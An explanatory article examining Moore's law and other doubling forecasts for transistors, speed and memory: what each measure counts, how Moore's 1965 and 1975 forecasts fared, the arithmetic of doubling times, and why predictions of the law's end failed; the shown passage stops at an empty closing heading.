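# Forecasts of doubling in processing power and memory, and how well they held

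## What exactly is said to double?

Since the 1960s, engineers, investors and writers have forecast the future of computing by assuming that some measure of it will keep doubling at a steady rate. The best-known of these forecasts is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady interval. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, put that interval at one year in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. People have since applied the name to the doubling of computer speed, memory and computing power per dollar, and some have used these trends to predict when machines would match the human brain. How well the forecasts held depends a good deal on which quantity they were about.

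### Transistors, chips and memory

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, the basic part of a modern chip. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, turns the current between the other two on or off. A few transistors wired together can compare two binary digits, and a few thousand can run a program. A chip, or integrated circuit, holds all its transistors and the wires between them on one piece of silicon. The factory makes them together by projecting the pattern with light onto a round wafer, then cuts the wafer into many chips. Intel's 4004 of 1971, the first single-chip processor, had 2,300 transistors and ran 60,000 instructions a second, according to *CPU DB*, an article on a Stanford University database of 790 processors. Ordinary programs run on a central processor, or CPU. A graphics processor, or GPU, does many simple calculations side by side, which suits AI.

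Shrinking transistors makes them cheaper because a factory's costs depend mostly on the area of silicon it processes, and very little on the number of transistors it prints there. Moore put finished silicon at about a billion dollars an acre, or $25 a square centimetre. Chipmakers held the cost per area nearly constant for decades, according to *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, by the lithography specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum. If engineers cut a transistor's length and width by 30 percent, its area falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of what it was. About twice as many then fit on the same silicon for about the same money, so each one costs about half as much.

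That saving disappears if the cost of silicon per unit area rises as fast as transistors shrink. In the decade before Mack wrote in 2015, the cost per area rose about 10 percent a year while the area per transistor fell about 25 percent, so the cost of a transistor still fell by about 17 percent a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) reports, based on a chart from the chip designer Qualcomm, that the decline had already levelled off around 2012.

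A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, such as "3 nm". Node names are now only labels, so extrapolating them does not predict the size of any part of a chip. For years the name matched both the length of a transistor's gate and half the distance from one wire to the next, which were about the same. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel K. Moore, describes how the names stopped matching these measurements: the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates, and Intel's "22 nm" node of 2011 had 26 nm gates and a half-distance between wires of 40 nm. On "5 nm" chips the half-distance was 18 nm. The names also don't compare well across companies. *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, from All About Industries, points out that Intel's "10 nm" is about as dense as the "7 nm" of its rivals TSMC and Samsung.

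DRAM, a computer's main working memory, stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor connected to a single transistor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to keep refreshing it. SRAM is faster but takes up more space, usually using six transistors per bit. It sits on the processor chip and serves as a cache, a small store for the data the processor needs most often. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside an AI processor. Flash memory and magnetic disks keep their contents when the power goes off.

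Caches, main memory (DRAM) and disks differ greatly in speed. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that a fetch from main memory takes more than 100 processor clock cycles, compared with two or three for the nearest cache. Disks are several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) slower than DRAM.

### Seven quantities under one name

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi traces how the meaning of "Moore's Law" shifted from the number of components on the cheapest chip to the processing power of a chip, then to the power of whole computers, and then to the price of computing. Each shift added a claim. Components can be counted without a theory of what they do, but processing power also depends on time and function, computing power on software and all the other hardware, and price on the market.

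Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second. MIPS, millions of instructions per second, is an older measure of processor speed. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware, usually adjusted for inflation.

| Quantity | Usual unit | What moves it besides smaller transistors |
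|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | a plain count | larger chips, more on-chip memory |
| Transistors per area | millions per square millimetre | tighter layout |
| Clock speed | gigahertz (billions of cycles per second) | voltage, heat, less work per cycle |
| Operations per second | MIPS or FLOP/s | more work per cycle, more processors per chip |
| Operations per dollar | FLOP/s per dollar | manufacturing cost, sales volume, the seller's margin |
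| Operations per joule | computations per kilowatt-hour | supply voltage, circuits that switch off when idle |
| Bits per dollar | gigabytes per dollar | stacked memory cells, competition among makers |

Transistors per chip can grow faster than transistors per area, though people often treat the two as the same thing. In the 25 years after Intel released its 80386 processor, the area of a transistor shrank almost 4,000-fold, while *CPU DB* reports that the number per chip grew 16,000-fold. The difference arose because chips grew from 103 square millimetres to as much as 296, and designers packed transistors more tightly. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) reports a similar pattern for GPUs, where smaller transistors alone could not keep up with Moore's law and larger chips made up part of the difference.

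A transistor count is also a poor guide to what a processor can do. In June 1998 Intel introduced a 300 MHz version of its Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors. The 300A, introduced a couple of months later, had 19 million. Tuomi explains that the added transistors were cache memory, which helps a processor avoid waiting but does no calculating.

The National Research Council breaks speed down into clock frequency, the average number of instructions completed per cycle, and the number of instructions a program needs. The press and marketing departments used clock frequency alone to represent speed. Peak figures are also misleading. IBM's Power 7, for example, could complete at most six instructions per cycle, while processors of this kind averaged slightly more than one on many real programs.

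For about three decades, confusing these measures did little harm because most of them rose together. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* describes the changes over one generation of two or three years. The number of transistors doubled, and the extra ones let the processor complete 1.4 times as many instructions per cycle. The same amount of energy could power 2.8 times as many switchings, so twice as many transistors could run at a clock speed 1.4 times higher without using more power. Processor speed therefore also roughly doubled (1.4 × 1.4).

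In later chip generations, the number of transistor switchings per unit of energy only doubled with each generation. Doubling the number of transistors used up that entire gain, so clock speed had to stay the same. This happened because Dennard scaling ended around 2005. Under that rule, shrinking a transistor and its voltage together made it faster while power per unit of chip area stayed constant.

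After that the curves separated. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares a 2004 Intel Pentium 4, which had about 125 million transistors, with a 2014 Core i7, which had about 1.4 billion but only a marginally faster clock. National Research Council data show that speed on standard test programs grew by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004 and much more slowly afterwards. *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month* (Koomey, 2017) puts the doubling time of computations per kilowatt-hour at 1.6 years from the mid-1940s to about 2000, and at 2.6 years afterwards.

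Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, found that transistor counts, meanwhile, were still on the old exponential line, with chips of 19 billion transistors. The additional transistors went into more cores, which are separate processors on the same chip. Extra cores speed up a single program only if it can divide its work among them. Stanford University describes recent progress in the cost per bit of DRAM and flash memory as modest. So "Moore's law continued" after 2005 can be true of the transistor count but badly wrong about nearly everything a computer user would notice.

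### The arithmetic of doubling

The doubling time is the time a quantity growing at a steady percentage rate takes to double. If a quantity starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of D years, then after t years it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/D).

Setting t to one year gives the yearly growth rate, g = 2^(1/D) − 1. For a doubling time of two years, g is √2 − 1, or about 41 percent. The doubling time for a given growth rate is D = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm.

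| Doubling time | Yearly growth | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024-fold | about 1 million-fold | about 1,100 trillion-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | 10,300-fold | 10.8 billion-fold |
| 24 months | 41% | 32-fold | 1,024-fold | 34 million-fold |
| 36 months | 26% | 10-fold | 102-fold | 104,000-fold |

The conversion is easy to get wrong, even in careful work. The management scholar Mollick (2006) fitted a curve to the density of DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and reported an improvement of 31 percent a year, "or a doubling around every 26 months". By the formula above, 31 percent a year means a doubling time of about 31 months, and 26 months means 38 percent a year. The 31 percent is probably the growth rate in the exponent of a continuous curve, e^(0.31t), which doubles in about 27 months.

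Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by ten. This is because taking logarithms of the formula gives log N = log N₀ + t × (log 2 / D), a line with slope log 2 / D. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means the rate has changed.

Large errors can look small on these logarithmic charts, though. On a chart that spans seven orders of magnitude, a twofold error takes up about 4 percent of the height. *More on Moore's Law* (Brenner, 2001) points out that the line on a published chart of Intel processors doubled about every 26 months, while the caption implied 18.

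The difference between doubling every 18 months and every 24 months matters more over longer periods. After t years, the ratio of the faster forecast to the slower one is 2^(t/1.5 − t/2) = 2^(t/6), so it doubles every six years. After three years the faster forecast is only 1.4 times higher, which is too small a difference to detect with a few noisy data points. It is about ten times higher after 20 years and about 320 times higher after 50 years.

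The number of transistors on a processor has doubled about every two years, and the 18 months most people remember gives counts that are far too high. From Tuomi's starting point of 2,250 transistors in 1971, doubling every 18 months gives about 1.5 billion in 2000, and doubling every two years gives about 52 million. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million. Over half a century from the 2,300 transistors of Intel's 4004, the 18-month rate gives 25 trillion and the two-year rate gives 77 billion. *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (Jani, 2021) reports 54 billion for the largest chip in its comparison, which works out at a doubling time of almost exactly two years.

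### When a doubling forecast holds

Judging such a forecast requires specifying the quantity, the rate, the date and the price, preferably before looking at the outcome. Mollick argues that Moore's law looked accurate partly because nobody specified them. The forecast was hard to prove wrong because its subject changed with the industry, moving from components in general to DRAM chips and later including the transistor counts and MIPS of processors, and because people set the doubling time after seeing the data.

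Errors in rate are easiest to understand as delays. With a doubling time of two years, a quantity that reaches half its forecast value is two years late. The Pentium 4's shortfall of 10 million transistors amounts to a delay of about seven months after 29 years, so the forecast was very good by any ordinary standard.

A chip can be dated by when it was announced, when it became available, or when it shipped in the greatest volume, and these dates can be years apart. Tuomi notes that DRAM chips reached 16 kilobits in 1976 if dated by availability, but perhaps only in 1983 if dated by peak volume. At a two-year doubling time, those seven years amount to a factor of about 11. A chart that dates early chips by volume and recent ones by announcement will therefore show faster growth than there was.

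Doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't necessarily double the number a buyer gets per dollar. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) plots the highest transistor count of each year where several processors are available, which is a fair way to follow the most advanced chips but shows little about the chip in an ordinary computer. While the cost of making a chip hardly depended on the number of components, the count was also a rough guide to how cheap each component was. Once that link weakens, a chip with twice the transistors at twice the price still meets a forecast of doubling transistors per chip, even though the number of transistors per dollar hasn't changed.

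## What did Gordon Moore forecast, and was he right?

In 1965, Moore expected the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip to double every year until 1975, but the actual number fell about one doubling short. In 1975, he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980. Growth slowed immediately, but the largest processors have followed the new rate fairly closely since then, though their growth has slowed somewhat over the last two decades.

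### Why there is a cheapest number of components

In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian maker of transistors and early integrated circuits. The magazine *Electronics* had asked him for an article on where the industry would be in ten years. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that an integrated circuit then cost much more than the same circuit wired from separate parts, and that the military was the main customer. Laws (2015), in *Moore's Law@50*, traces the article to an internal Fairchild document meant to persuade customers to use the newest chips. The forecast was partly a sales pitch, and Moore later said he never expected it to be precise.

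Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, started from the cost of a component, meaning a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor. A small chip and its package cost about the same whether they hold five components or ten, so at first, adding components lowers the cost of each one. But a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin the whole chip. Past a certain number of components, losses from defective chips outweigh the saving. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip in 1965, up from about ten in 1962.

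A simple model, which is not in Moore's article, shows why the cheapest number moves. Suppose a chip costs C to make and package, and defects fall at random, with one for every N₀ components on average. The share of chips that work is then e^(−N/N₀), and a working component costs

c(N) = C × e^(N/N₀) / N.

The cost per component is lowest when N = N₀. If N₀ is 50, a component on a 10-component chip costs 2.2 times the minimum, and one on a 200-component chip costs five times the minimum. If the factory halves its defects, the number of components that minimizes this cost doubles to 100, and the minimum cost halves. Cleaner manufacturing therefore leads to larger chips that are cheaper per component, even if the components stay the same size.

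Many engineers doubted that this could work. Only 10 to 20 percent of individual transistors came out usable, and critics calculated that even at 20 percent, eight transistors would all work only about once in 390,000 attempts. Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum that this calculation wrongly treated failures as independent. Defects take up space, so a single one often destroys several neighbouring transistors. A chip with eight transistors therefore worked about as often as a single transistor did.

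### From five points to 65,000 components

Moore took his growth rate from five devices, all made by Fairchild, but did not name them on his graph. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* identifies them from an old laboratory memo and photograph that Laws had matched.

| Year | Device | Components | Growth since the previous device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | single transistor | 1 | – |
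| 1962 | logic gate | 7 | 1.9-fold a year |
| 1963 | half-shift register (probably) | 18 | 2.6-fold |
| 1964 | flip-flop | 34 | 1.9-fold |
| 1965 | decade counter | 58 | 1.7-fold |

That makes 5.9 doublings in six years, so "a factor of two per year" was a fair summary. But Moore had very little data. The first device was not an integrated circuit, and the last was still in Fairchild's laboratory when he plotted it. Growth had also slowed in each of the last two years. Someone who fitted a curve to the four integrated circuits alone might well have drawn it bending downwards and forecast much less for 1975.

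Moore drew a straight line on a graph whose vertical axis was in powers of two. The line rose from 2⁰ in 1959 to roughly 2⁶, or 64, in 1965. Ten more doublings give 2¹⁶, or 65,536, in 1975, which he rounded to 65,000. The article's other round numbers don't quite match this. Tom Halfhill pointed out in Microprocessor Report (2004) that yearly doubling from 50 components gives 1,600 in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975, but Moore wrote 1,000 and 65,000.

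Moore checked that such a chip was physically possible. Fairchild could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows a quarter of a million per square inch. The 65,000 components would need about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were already an inch or more across. The forecast therefore required closer packing, with almost no space wasted on wiring, and far fewer defects, but not smaller transistors.

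### Nine doublings in ten years

Moore reviewed the forecast himself at an engineering conference. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he plotted a 16,384-bit Intel memory chip for that year. The chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which holds bits as packets of charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. In a later review, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore gave the chip's component count as 32,000, or two per bit.

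Going from 64 components to 32,768 takes nine doublings, and the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* gives the same number. Moore's forecast was twice the actual figure, or one year early, and the actual doubling time was a little over 13 months. This was very close for a ten-year extrapolation from five data points.

The choice of chip made the forecast look more accurate, though. Moore's 1995 lecture describes the CCD memory as already on the market in 1975, while his 2006 chapter describes it as something Intel was still working on. Stray alpha particles from the packaging could wipe out several bits at once, and Intel gave up on CCD memories after the first. Tuomi dates the first 16-kilobit DRAM to 1976. Using that chip instead, and again counting each bit as two components, gives nine doublings in eleven years, or nearly 15 months each.

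The review also checked Moore's forecast against a different quantity. He had forecast the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest, but he compared this with the number on the most complex chips on sale. In 1995 he defended the comparison by arguing that the cost per component rises so steeply beyond the cheapest number that the most complex chips can't have many more components. That is plausible for the 1960s, when yields were poor, but less so for later decades, when makers sold very large chips at very high prices.

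Executives from three chip companies also made predictions at a 1964 conference, looking about ten years ahead. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates a year, Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Moore later combined these predictions and found that the whole industry would need 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. He had thought Haggerty the most perceptive of the three and Knowles ridiculous. Knowles turned out to be right and Hogan roughly right, while Haggerty's prediction was far too low.

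### Why one year became two

In the 1975 speech Moore also asked where the growth had come from. Yearly doubling from 1959 to 1975 makes 16 doublings, or about 65,000-fold growth. He divided it into three factors, which multiply together:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | about 32 | 5.0 |
| "Cleverness" in devices and layout | about 100 | 6.6 |

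Factories could make larger chips because they had reduced the density of defects. Lines had shrunk from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 micrometres. Moore attributed the rest of the increase in components per chip to cleverness. Engineers had removed the empty space that isolated components from each other, and newer types of transistor packed more tightly.

Moore saw no reason for the first two trends to change soon, but he thought cleverness had little left to contribute. In a CCD memory, the active parts already lie side by side with no contacts between them, so he thought better packing could add at most another factor of four. Without cleverness, he reasoned, about half of the yearly progress would disappear, and a doubling would take two years.

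Moore deliberately rounded to "half." Larger chips and finer lines together account for 9.3 of the 16 doublings, or 58 percent. At that pace a doubling takes 16 / 9.3 = 1.7 years, or about 21 months. Moore said in 1995 that he hadn't thought the data good enough for a more exact figure. The unrounded figure would have fit memory chips better. Going from the 16-kilobit CCD of 1975 to the 64-megabit DRAM that he expected in 1995 or 1996 takes 12 doublings in 20 or 21 years, or one every 20 to 21 months.

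Moore predicted the slower rate of growth better than he predicted when it would begin. He knew that Intel had CCD memories of 64 and 256 kilobits on the way, so he expected yearly doubling to continue for up to five more years. When CCD memories failed, growth slowed immediately. If yearly doubling had lasted until 1980, chips would have held 32 times as many components as in 1975. At the slower rate they held 5.7 times as many, so a forecast with the full five-year delay was 5.7 times too high from then on. "I knew too much," he wrote in 2006. His private knowledge of products in the laboratory had made the forecast less accurate than the plain calculation would have been.

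Moore also extrapolated the growth in wafer size, partly as a joke, and found that wafers would be 57 inches across in 2000. The industry was using 12-inch wafers when he told the story.

### Where "18 months" came from

Moore never gave 18 months as the doubling time. He said so in a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, and again at a 2003 conference, where he credited the number to his Intel colleague Dave House (Moore 2003, *Keynote Transcript*). According to a fuller explanation reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, House reasoned that transistor counts were doubling every two years and each transistor was also getting faster, so computer performance would double every 18 months.

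To get from one rate to the other, each transistor had to contribute only about 12 percent more to performance each year. According to the 2003 talk, the performance of Intel's processors actually doubled about every 20 months. House's figure, which Semiconductor Engineering dates to around 1975, was thus a reasonable forecast of performance, but people then applied it to transistor counts.

Halfhill says instead that people who wanted a better fit split the difference between 12 and 24 months. Moore's account is more believable, since he worked with House and the reasoning he describes leads to 18 months. The confusion may also have lasted because 18 months was about right for memory chips. Mack reports that they doubled about that often because their repeating arrays are easier to design, while processors took about two years.

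Doubling every 18 months is much too fast for processors, and Halfhill found that doubling every two years fitted the chips of 2004 far better. Starting from 50 transistors in 1965, the two-year rate gives 37 million for 2004, which he called "just about right" for an affordable processor. That is generous, because Intel's Pentium 4 of that year had 125 million. The figure is too low because the calculation applies the two-year rate to the decade from 1965 to 1975, when counts were doubling almost every year. Starting from the 32,000 components of 1975 instead gives about 740 million for 2004. Intel's largest processor that year, a version of the Itanium 2, had 592 million transistors, which put it only eight months behind the two-year rate.

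### The two-year rule up to 2025

Most tests of the rule start from Intel's 4004 processor, with 2,300 transistors in 1971. The 48 years to 2019 allow 24 doublings, and the 54 years to 2025 allow 27:

2,300 × 2²⁴ ≈ 39 billion, and 2,300 × 2²⁷ ≈ 309 billion.

In 2019 the largest processors were almost exactly on this line. AMD's server processor "Rome" had 39.5 billion transistors, and Amazon's Graviton2 had about 30 billion, which put it nine months behind. In 2025 the leading AI processor, Nvidia's Blackwell, had 208 billion transistors. That was two-thirds of the forecast, which put it 14 months behind after more than half a century.

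However, Rome and Blackwell are not single chips in Moore's sense. Rome has nine dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in one package, and Blackwell has two dies of 104 billion transistors each. If only single dies count, the processors of 2025 had a third of the forecast number of transistors and were about three years late.

Adding a second die doubles the transistors in a product, but it also roughly doubles the silicon. Splitting a processor into several dies does save money, though, because a defect ruins only a small die instead of a large one. Moore anticipated this in 1965, when he wrote that it might be more economical to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged parts. The AI company Cerebras takes the opposite approach and makes a processor that fills most of a wafer. Its 2019 model had 1.2 trillion transistors, 31 times the forecast.

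The result also depends on the starting point. The 4004 was a small chip for its time, and if the rule starts from the 1975 memory chip instead, the figure for 2025 is 1.1 trillion. The pace also changed between 1971 and 2025. In 2004 the Itanium 2 had nearly three times the count projected from the 4004, but in 2025 Blackwell was below the projection. Between those two products the count grew 351-fold in 21 years, a doubling every two and a half years, even with Blackwell's second die included. This figure is rough because it compares only two products, of different kinds.

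A fit to many more chips also suggests a slowdown, though less firmly. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026) is an automated regression on Wikipedia's list of processors from 1970 to 2026. It gives a doubling time of 2.12 years (95 percent confidence interval 2.05 to 2.20). When the data are split at the median year, the doubling time rises from 2.08 years in the earlier half to 2.44 in the later half. If the rate had never changed, a difference that large would still occur by chance about one time in six, so this test alone can't establish a slowdown.

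### Record chips and average chips

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, is more definite. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, October 2026) graphs transistors per CPU from 1975 to 2025 and concludes that Moore's law "is definitely slowing". The graph shows the geometric mean for each year (the average on a logarithmic scale), a straight line fitted to the whole period, and a line for doubling every two years. If the fitted line rises less steeply than the two-year line, that shows only that growth was slower than Moore's rate on average. To show that growth is slowing, the later means have to fall below the earlier trend.

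The graph comes from a database that Koomey and Zachary Schmidt began about five years earlier and later merged with work by Neil Thompson's group at MIT. Koomey (2026) reports in *MIT processor database just released* that MIT made the database public on 17 November 2026. It covers CPUs and GPUs, and the team plans to add other kinds of processor. Before that release, anyone testing the rule mostly had to rely on older collections or on lists of well-known chips, which over-represent the largest chips.

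The average transistor count of new processors can grow more slowly even while the record doubles every two years. Suppose makers release three processors in one year, with 1, 4 and 16 billion transistors, and three more two years later, with 1, 4 and 32 billion. The record has doubled, but the geometric mean has risen only from 4 billion to about 5 billion, and at that pace it would take six years to double. The record can also rise just because makers release more designs, since a larger group is more likely to include one with an unusually high count.

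In *Keynote Transcript*, from an Intel conference, Moore (1997) noted that the newest processors had dropped slightly below the trend. He explained that Intel could have put more transistors on them but chose not to because large chips were expensive. According to Mack, factories could economically put more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip by 2015, but few products came close to that number. The chips with the most transistors in recent years are also mostly GPUs and other AI processors, which a graph of CPUs leaves out. The yearly average therefore reflects the chips designers usually find worth building, which are smaller than the largest ones the industry can build when a customer will pay for them.

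Transistor density avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't rise when a maker uses more silicon. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found that density grew in six waves between 1959 and 2013 rather than steadily. In each wave, it grew at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly at all for at least three. They fitted the waves with a series of S-curves, each of which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. A wave of exactly tenfold growth in six years followed by three flat years averages one doubling every 2.7 years, but density doubles every 1.8 years during the rise. Several S-curves will always fit past data more closely than one straight line, because each one adds parameters to adjust, so the close fit is not strong evidence that a seventh wave will follow.

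Someone who looked at density during one of the pauses could have concluded that Moore's law was over, and would have been proved wrong within a few years. The slower growth between the Itanium 2 and Blackwell is harder to explain as a pause, because the 21 years between them is long enough for two full waves.

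## Why did Moore's law outlast so many forecasts of its end?

Most people who predicted the end of Moore's law had found a real limit on the transistors or light sources of their day, but they wrongly assumed that chipmakers would keep using them. Chipmakers changed the design instead, though each doubling took more researchers and more expensive factories. The industry used to beat its own roadmaps, but lately it has fallen years behind them. The many failed predictions are therefore weak evidence that the next one will fail.

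### The smallest workable transistor

Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, calculated how small a transistor could get before it stopped working. In the type they studied, current flows through a channel between the source and the drain. A gate, separated from the silicon below by a thin layer of silicon dioxide, switches the current on and off. The source and the drain each have a zone around them with almost no free charge. If the channel is so short that these zones meet, the gate can't switch the current off.

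Engineers can shrink the zones by adding more impurity atoms to the silicon. But the gate then needs a stronger electric field to turn the transistor on, and too strong a field destroys the oxide. Lowering the supply voltage also shrinks the zones, but it requires a thinner oxide. If the oxide is thinner than about 5 nm, too many electrons pass through it by quantum tunnelling.

With a 2-volt supply, the shortest workable channel was about 0.4 micrometres (µm), a tenth of the shortest in use at the time. At 0.7 volts, the lowest supply Hoeneisen and Mead thought practical for such small devices, it was about 0.15 µm. The absolute minimum was 0.02 µm. Chips could then hold about a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971. With transistor counts doubling every year, they expected the industry to reach the limit within a decade.

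The industry took longer than that to reach the smallest transistor Hoeneisen and Mead had thought practical, and then it kept making transistors smaller. Scientific American reported that Intel's Pentium II had circuit lines 0.25 µm wide in 1997. The "130 nm" chips of the early 2000s had gates 0.07 µm long, half the length Hoeneisen and Mead had thought practical. Their absolute minimum held up much better, since Intel's gates were still 0.026 µm long in 2011.

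Hoeneisen and Mead had limited their claim to flat transistors made of silicon and silicon dioxide, and chipmakers eventually gave up both the flat shape and the oxide. Intel switched to a hafnium-based insulator in 2007. The industry also adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around three sides of an upright fin and so controls the current better, as *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains. Researchers at the chipmaker TSMC had already gone further in the laboratory in 2004, showing nanowire transistors with 5 nm gates and 1 nm of oxide, according to *Scaling down to Planck's length?*.

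### How fine a line can light draw?

Factories print chips by optical lithography, which projects a pattern through a lens onto a light-sensitive coating called a resist. The narrowest line they can print is

R = k₁ × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the resist and the rest of the process. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, used this formula to reconstruct why experts in the late 1970s expected optical lithography to stop at 1.4 µm, and why it didn't.

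| | Wavelength | NA | k₁ | Narrowest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 µm |
| Limit forecast around 1978 | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.4 µm |
| Same light, larger lens | 240 nm | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 µm |
| Same light and lens, best k₁ in research | 240 nm | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 µm |

The experts allowed for shorter wavelengths but treated the lens and k₁ as fixed. Tripling the lens size and halving k₁ then lowered the limit sixfold, with no further change in wavelength.

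Forecasters had good reasons to think the numerical aperture (NA) of lithography machines couldn't increase. The machines of the time focused light with mirrors, which are hard to build with an NA above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses arrived in 1978, and Nikon and Canon then improved those lenses far more than forecasters had expected.

Focus was another obstacle, because a larger lens keeps the image sharp over a smaller depth, 0.5 × λ / NA². Chipmakers wanted that depth to be three times the width of the narrowest line. With k₁ at 1, the ratio of depth to line width is 0.5 / NA, so a ratio of three again gives an NA of 0.167. But chipmakers learned to control their process well enough to work with a ratio of one, which allows an NA of 0.5.

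Meanwhile, IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, the expected replacement for optical lithography. Its developers had first aimed for lines of 1 to 1.5 µm, but by 1994 they needed about 0.1 µm to compete. Experts by then put the optical limit at 0.2 µm, and Henderson calculated that the industry would reach it in three or four years at the pace of the time, but that forecast also failed.

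Moore made a similar forecast in 1995. For lines narrower than 0.18 µm, he said, "I do not see any way that conventional optics carries us any further." He admitted that people had said the same about 1 µm, but argued that this time almost every material absorbs the necessary wavelengths. Two years later he told Scientific American that 0.18 µm and probably 0.13 µm looked possible with optics. On a roadmap from about that time, optical lithography ended after 0.13 µm, but Resor reported in a trade journal that the roadmap was out of date within four years because makers had used better lenses to get finer lines from existing light sources.

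Chipmakers then kept using 193 nm light for about another two decades. Engineers put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the NA to 1.35. In 2011, half the distance from one wire to the next on Intel's newest chips was 40 nm, which gives a k₁ of about 0.28 in the formula. For even finer patterns, factories split one layer across several exposures.

Chipmakers began using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, in mass production only around 2019. Moore had described it in the 1997 interview, when Intel was already trying to assemble a consortium to develop it. He was right that chipmaking would eventually need a different kind of light, but the change came nearly 20 years later than he expected.

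### Random noise

The physicist Laszlo Kish predicted in *End of Moore's law* (2002) that thermal noise could abruptly break the trend within six to eight years. Heat makes electrons move at random, so the voltage on any small part of a circuit fluctuates. The typical size of the fluctuation is √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the capacitance (how much charge the part stores per volt). Smaller transistors have less capacitance and therefore more noise. Chipmakers were also lowering supply voltages to limit heat, which reduced the voltage difference between a 0 and a 1. Dumé reported in *Noise threatens Moore's Law* (2002) that Kish expected trouble at around 40 nm and below.

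A rough calculation shows why the break would be abrupt. The chance that noise flips a bit at any moment is about e^(−r²/2), where r is the ratio of the switching voltage to the noise. If a chip has a billion transistors, each with a billion chances to fail per second, and r is 12, the chip makes about one error every 600,000 years. Halving the capacitance lowers r to 8.5, and the chip then makes more than 200 errors a second.

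In May 2005, *Why did Intel fail with 60 nanometers?* (Kish and Li, 2005) cited Intel's supposed failure at 65 nm as a sign that the end of Moore's law was near. That October, Intel announced that it was selling 65 nm chips, according to *Intel First to Demonstrate Working 45 nm Chips* (Bohr, 2006). In January 2006, Intel announced a working 45 nm memory chip with more than a billion transistors (Intel, 2006). By January 2008 it was introducing 45 nm notebook processors, and by 2011 its gates were well below 40 nm.

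Kish's point about noise was sound, but his timing depended on clock speeds continuing to rise, which would have forced voltages down further. Chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds around 2005 but kept adding transistors.

### What the forecasters held fixed

| Forecast | Limit | Held fixed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972 | 0.4 µm channel at 2 volts | flat shape, silicon dioxide, voltage | lower voltage, then new materials and shapes |
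| Lithography experts, about 1978 | 1.4 µm lines | lens size, k₁ | larger lenses, better resists |
| Moore, 1995 | 0.18 µm lines | conventional optics | better lenses, water, repeated exposures |
| Kish, 2002 | about 40 nm | rising clock speed | clock speeds levelled off |

Henderson argues that long experience with one design makes its current performance look like a law of nature. Engineers had treated 0.167 as the largest practical numerical aperture for a lens for so long that they forgot how many assumptions it depended on. Two of the formula's three inputs reflected what lens makers and chemists could do in 1977, though the formula looked like pure physics. She notes that if X-rays had replaced light on schedule, the prediction would have looked like a sound deduction from physics.

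People who just extended the trend did better. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988), from Bell Labs, noted that the smallest features had been shrinking by about 13 percent a year, which would take them to 0.1 µm around 2000. Transistors were about that size at the end of 2002, according to Dumé, so the extrapolation was roughly two years early.

Chipmakers had unusually strong reasons to find a way around each limit. Smaller transistors were faster, cheaper and more reliable, and they used less power, so engineers rarely had to trade one benefit for another. Moore also credited customers, who bought far more electronics whenever prices fell.

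### Did the industry make the forecast come true?

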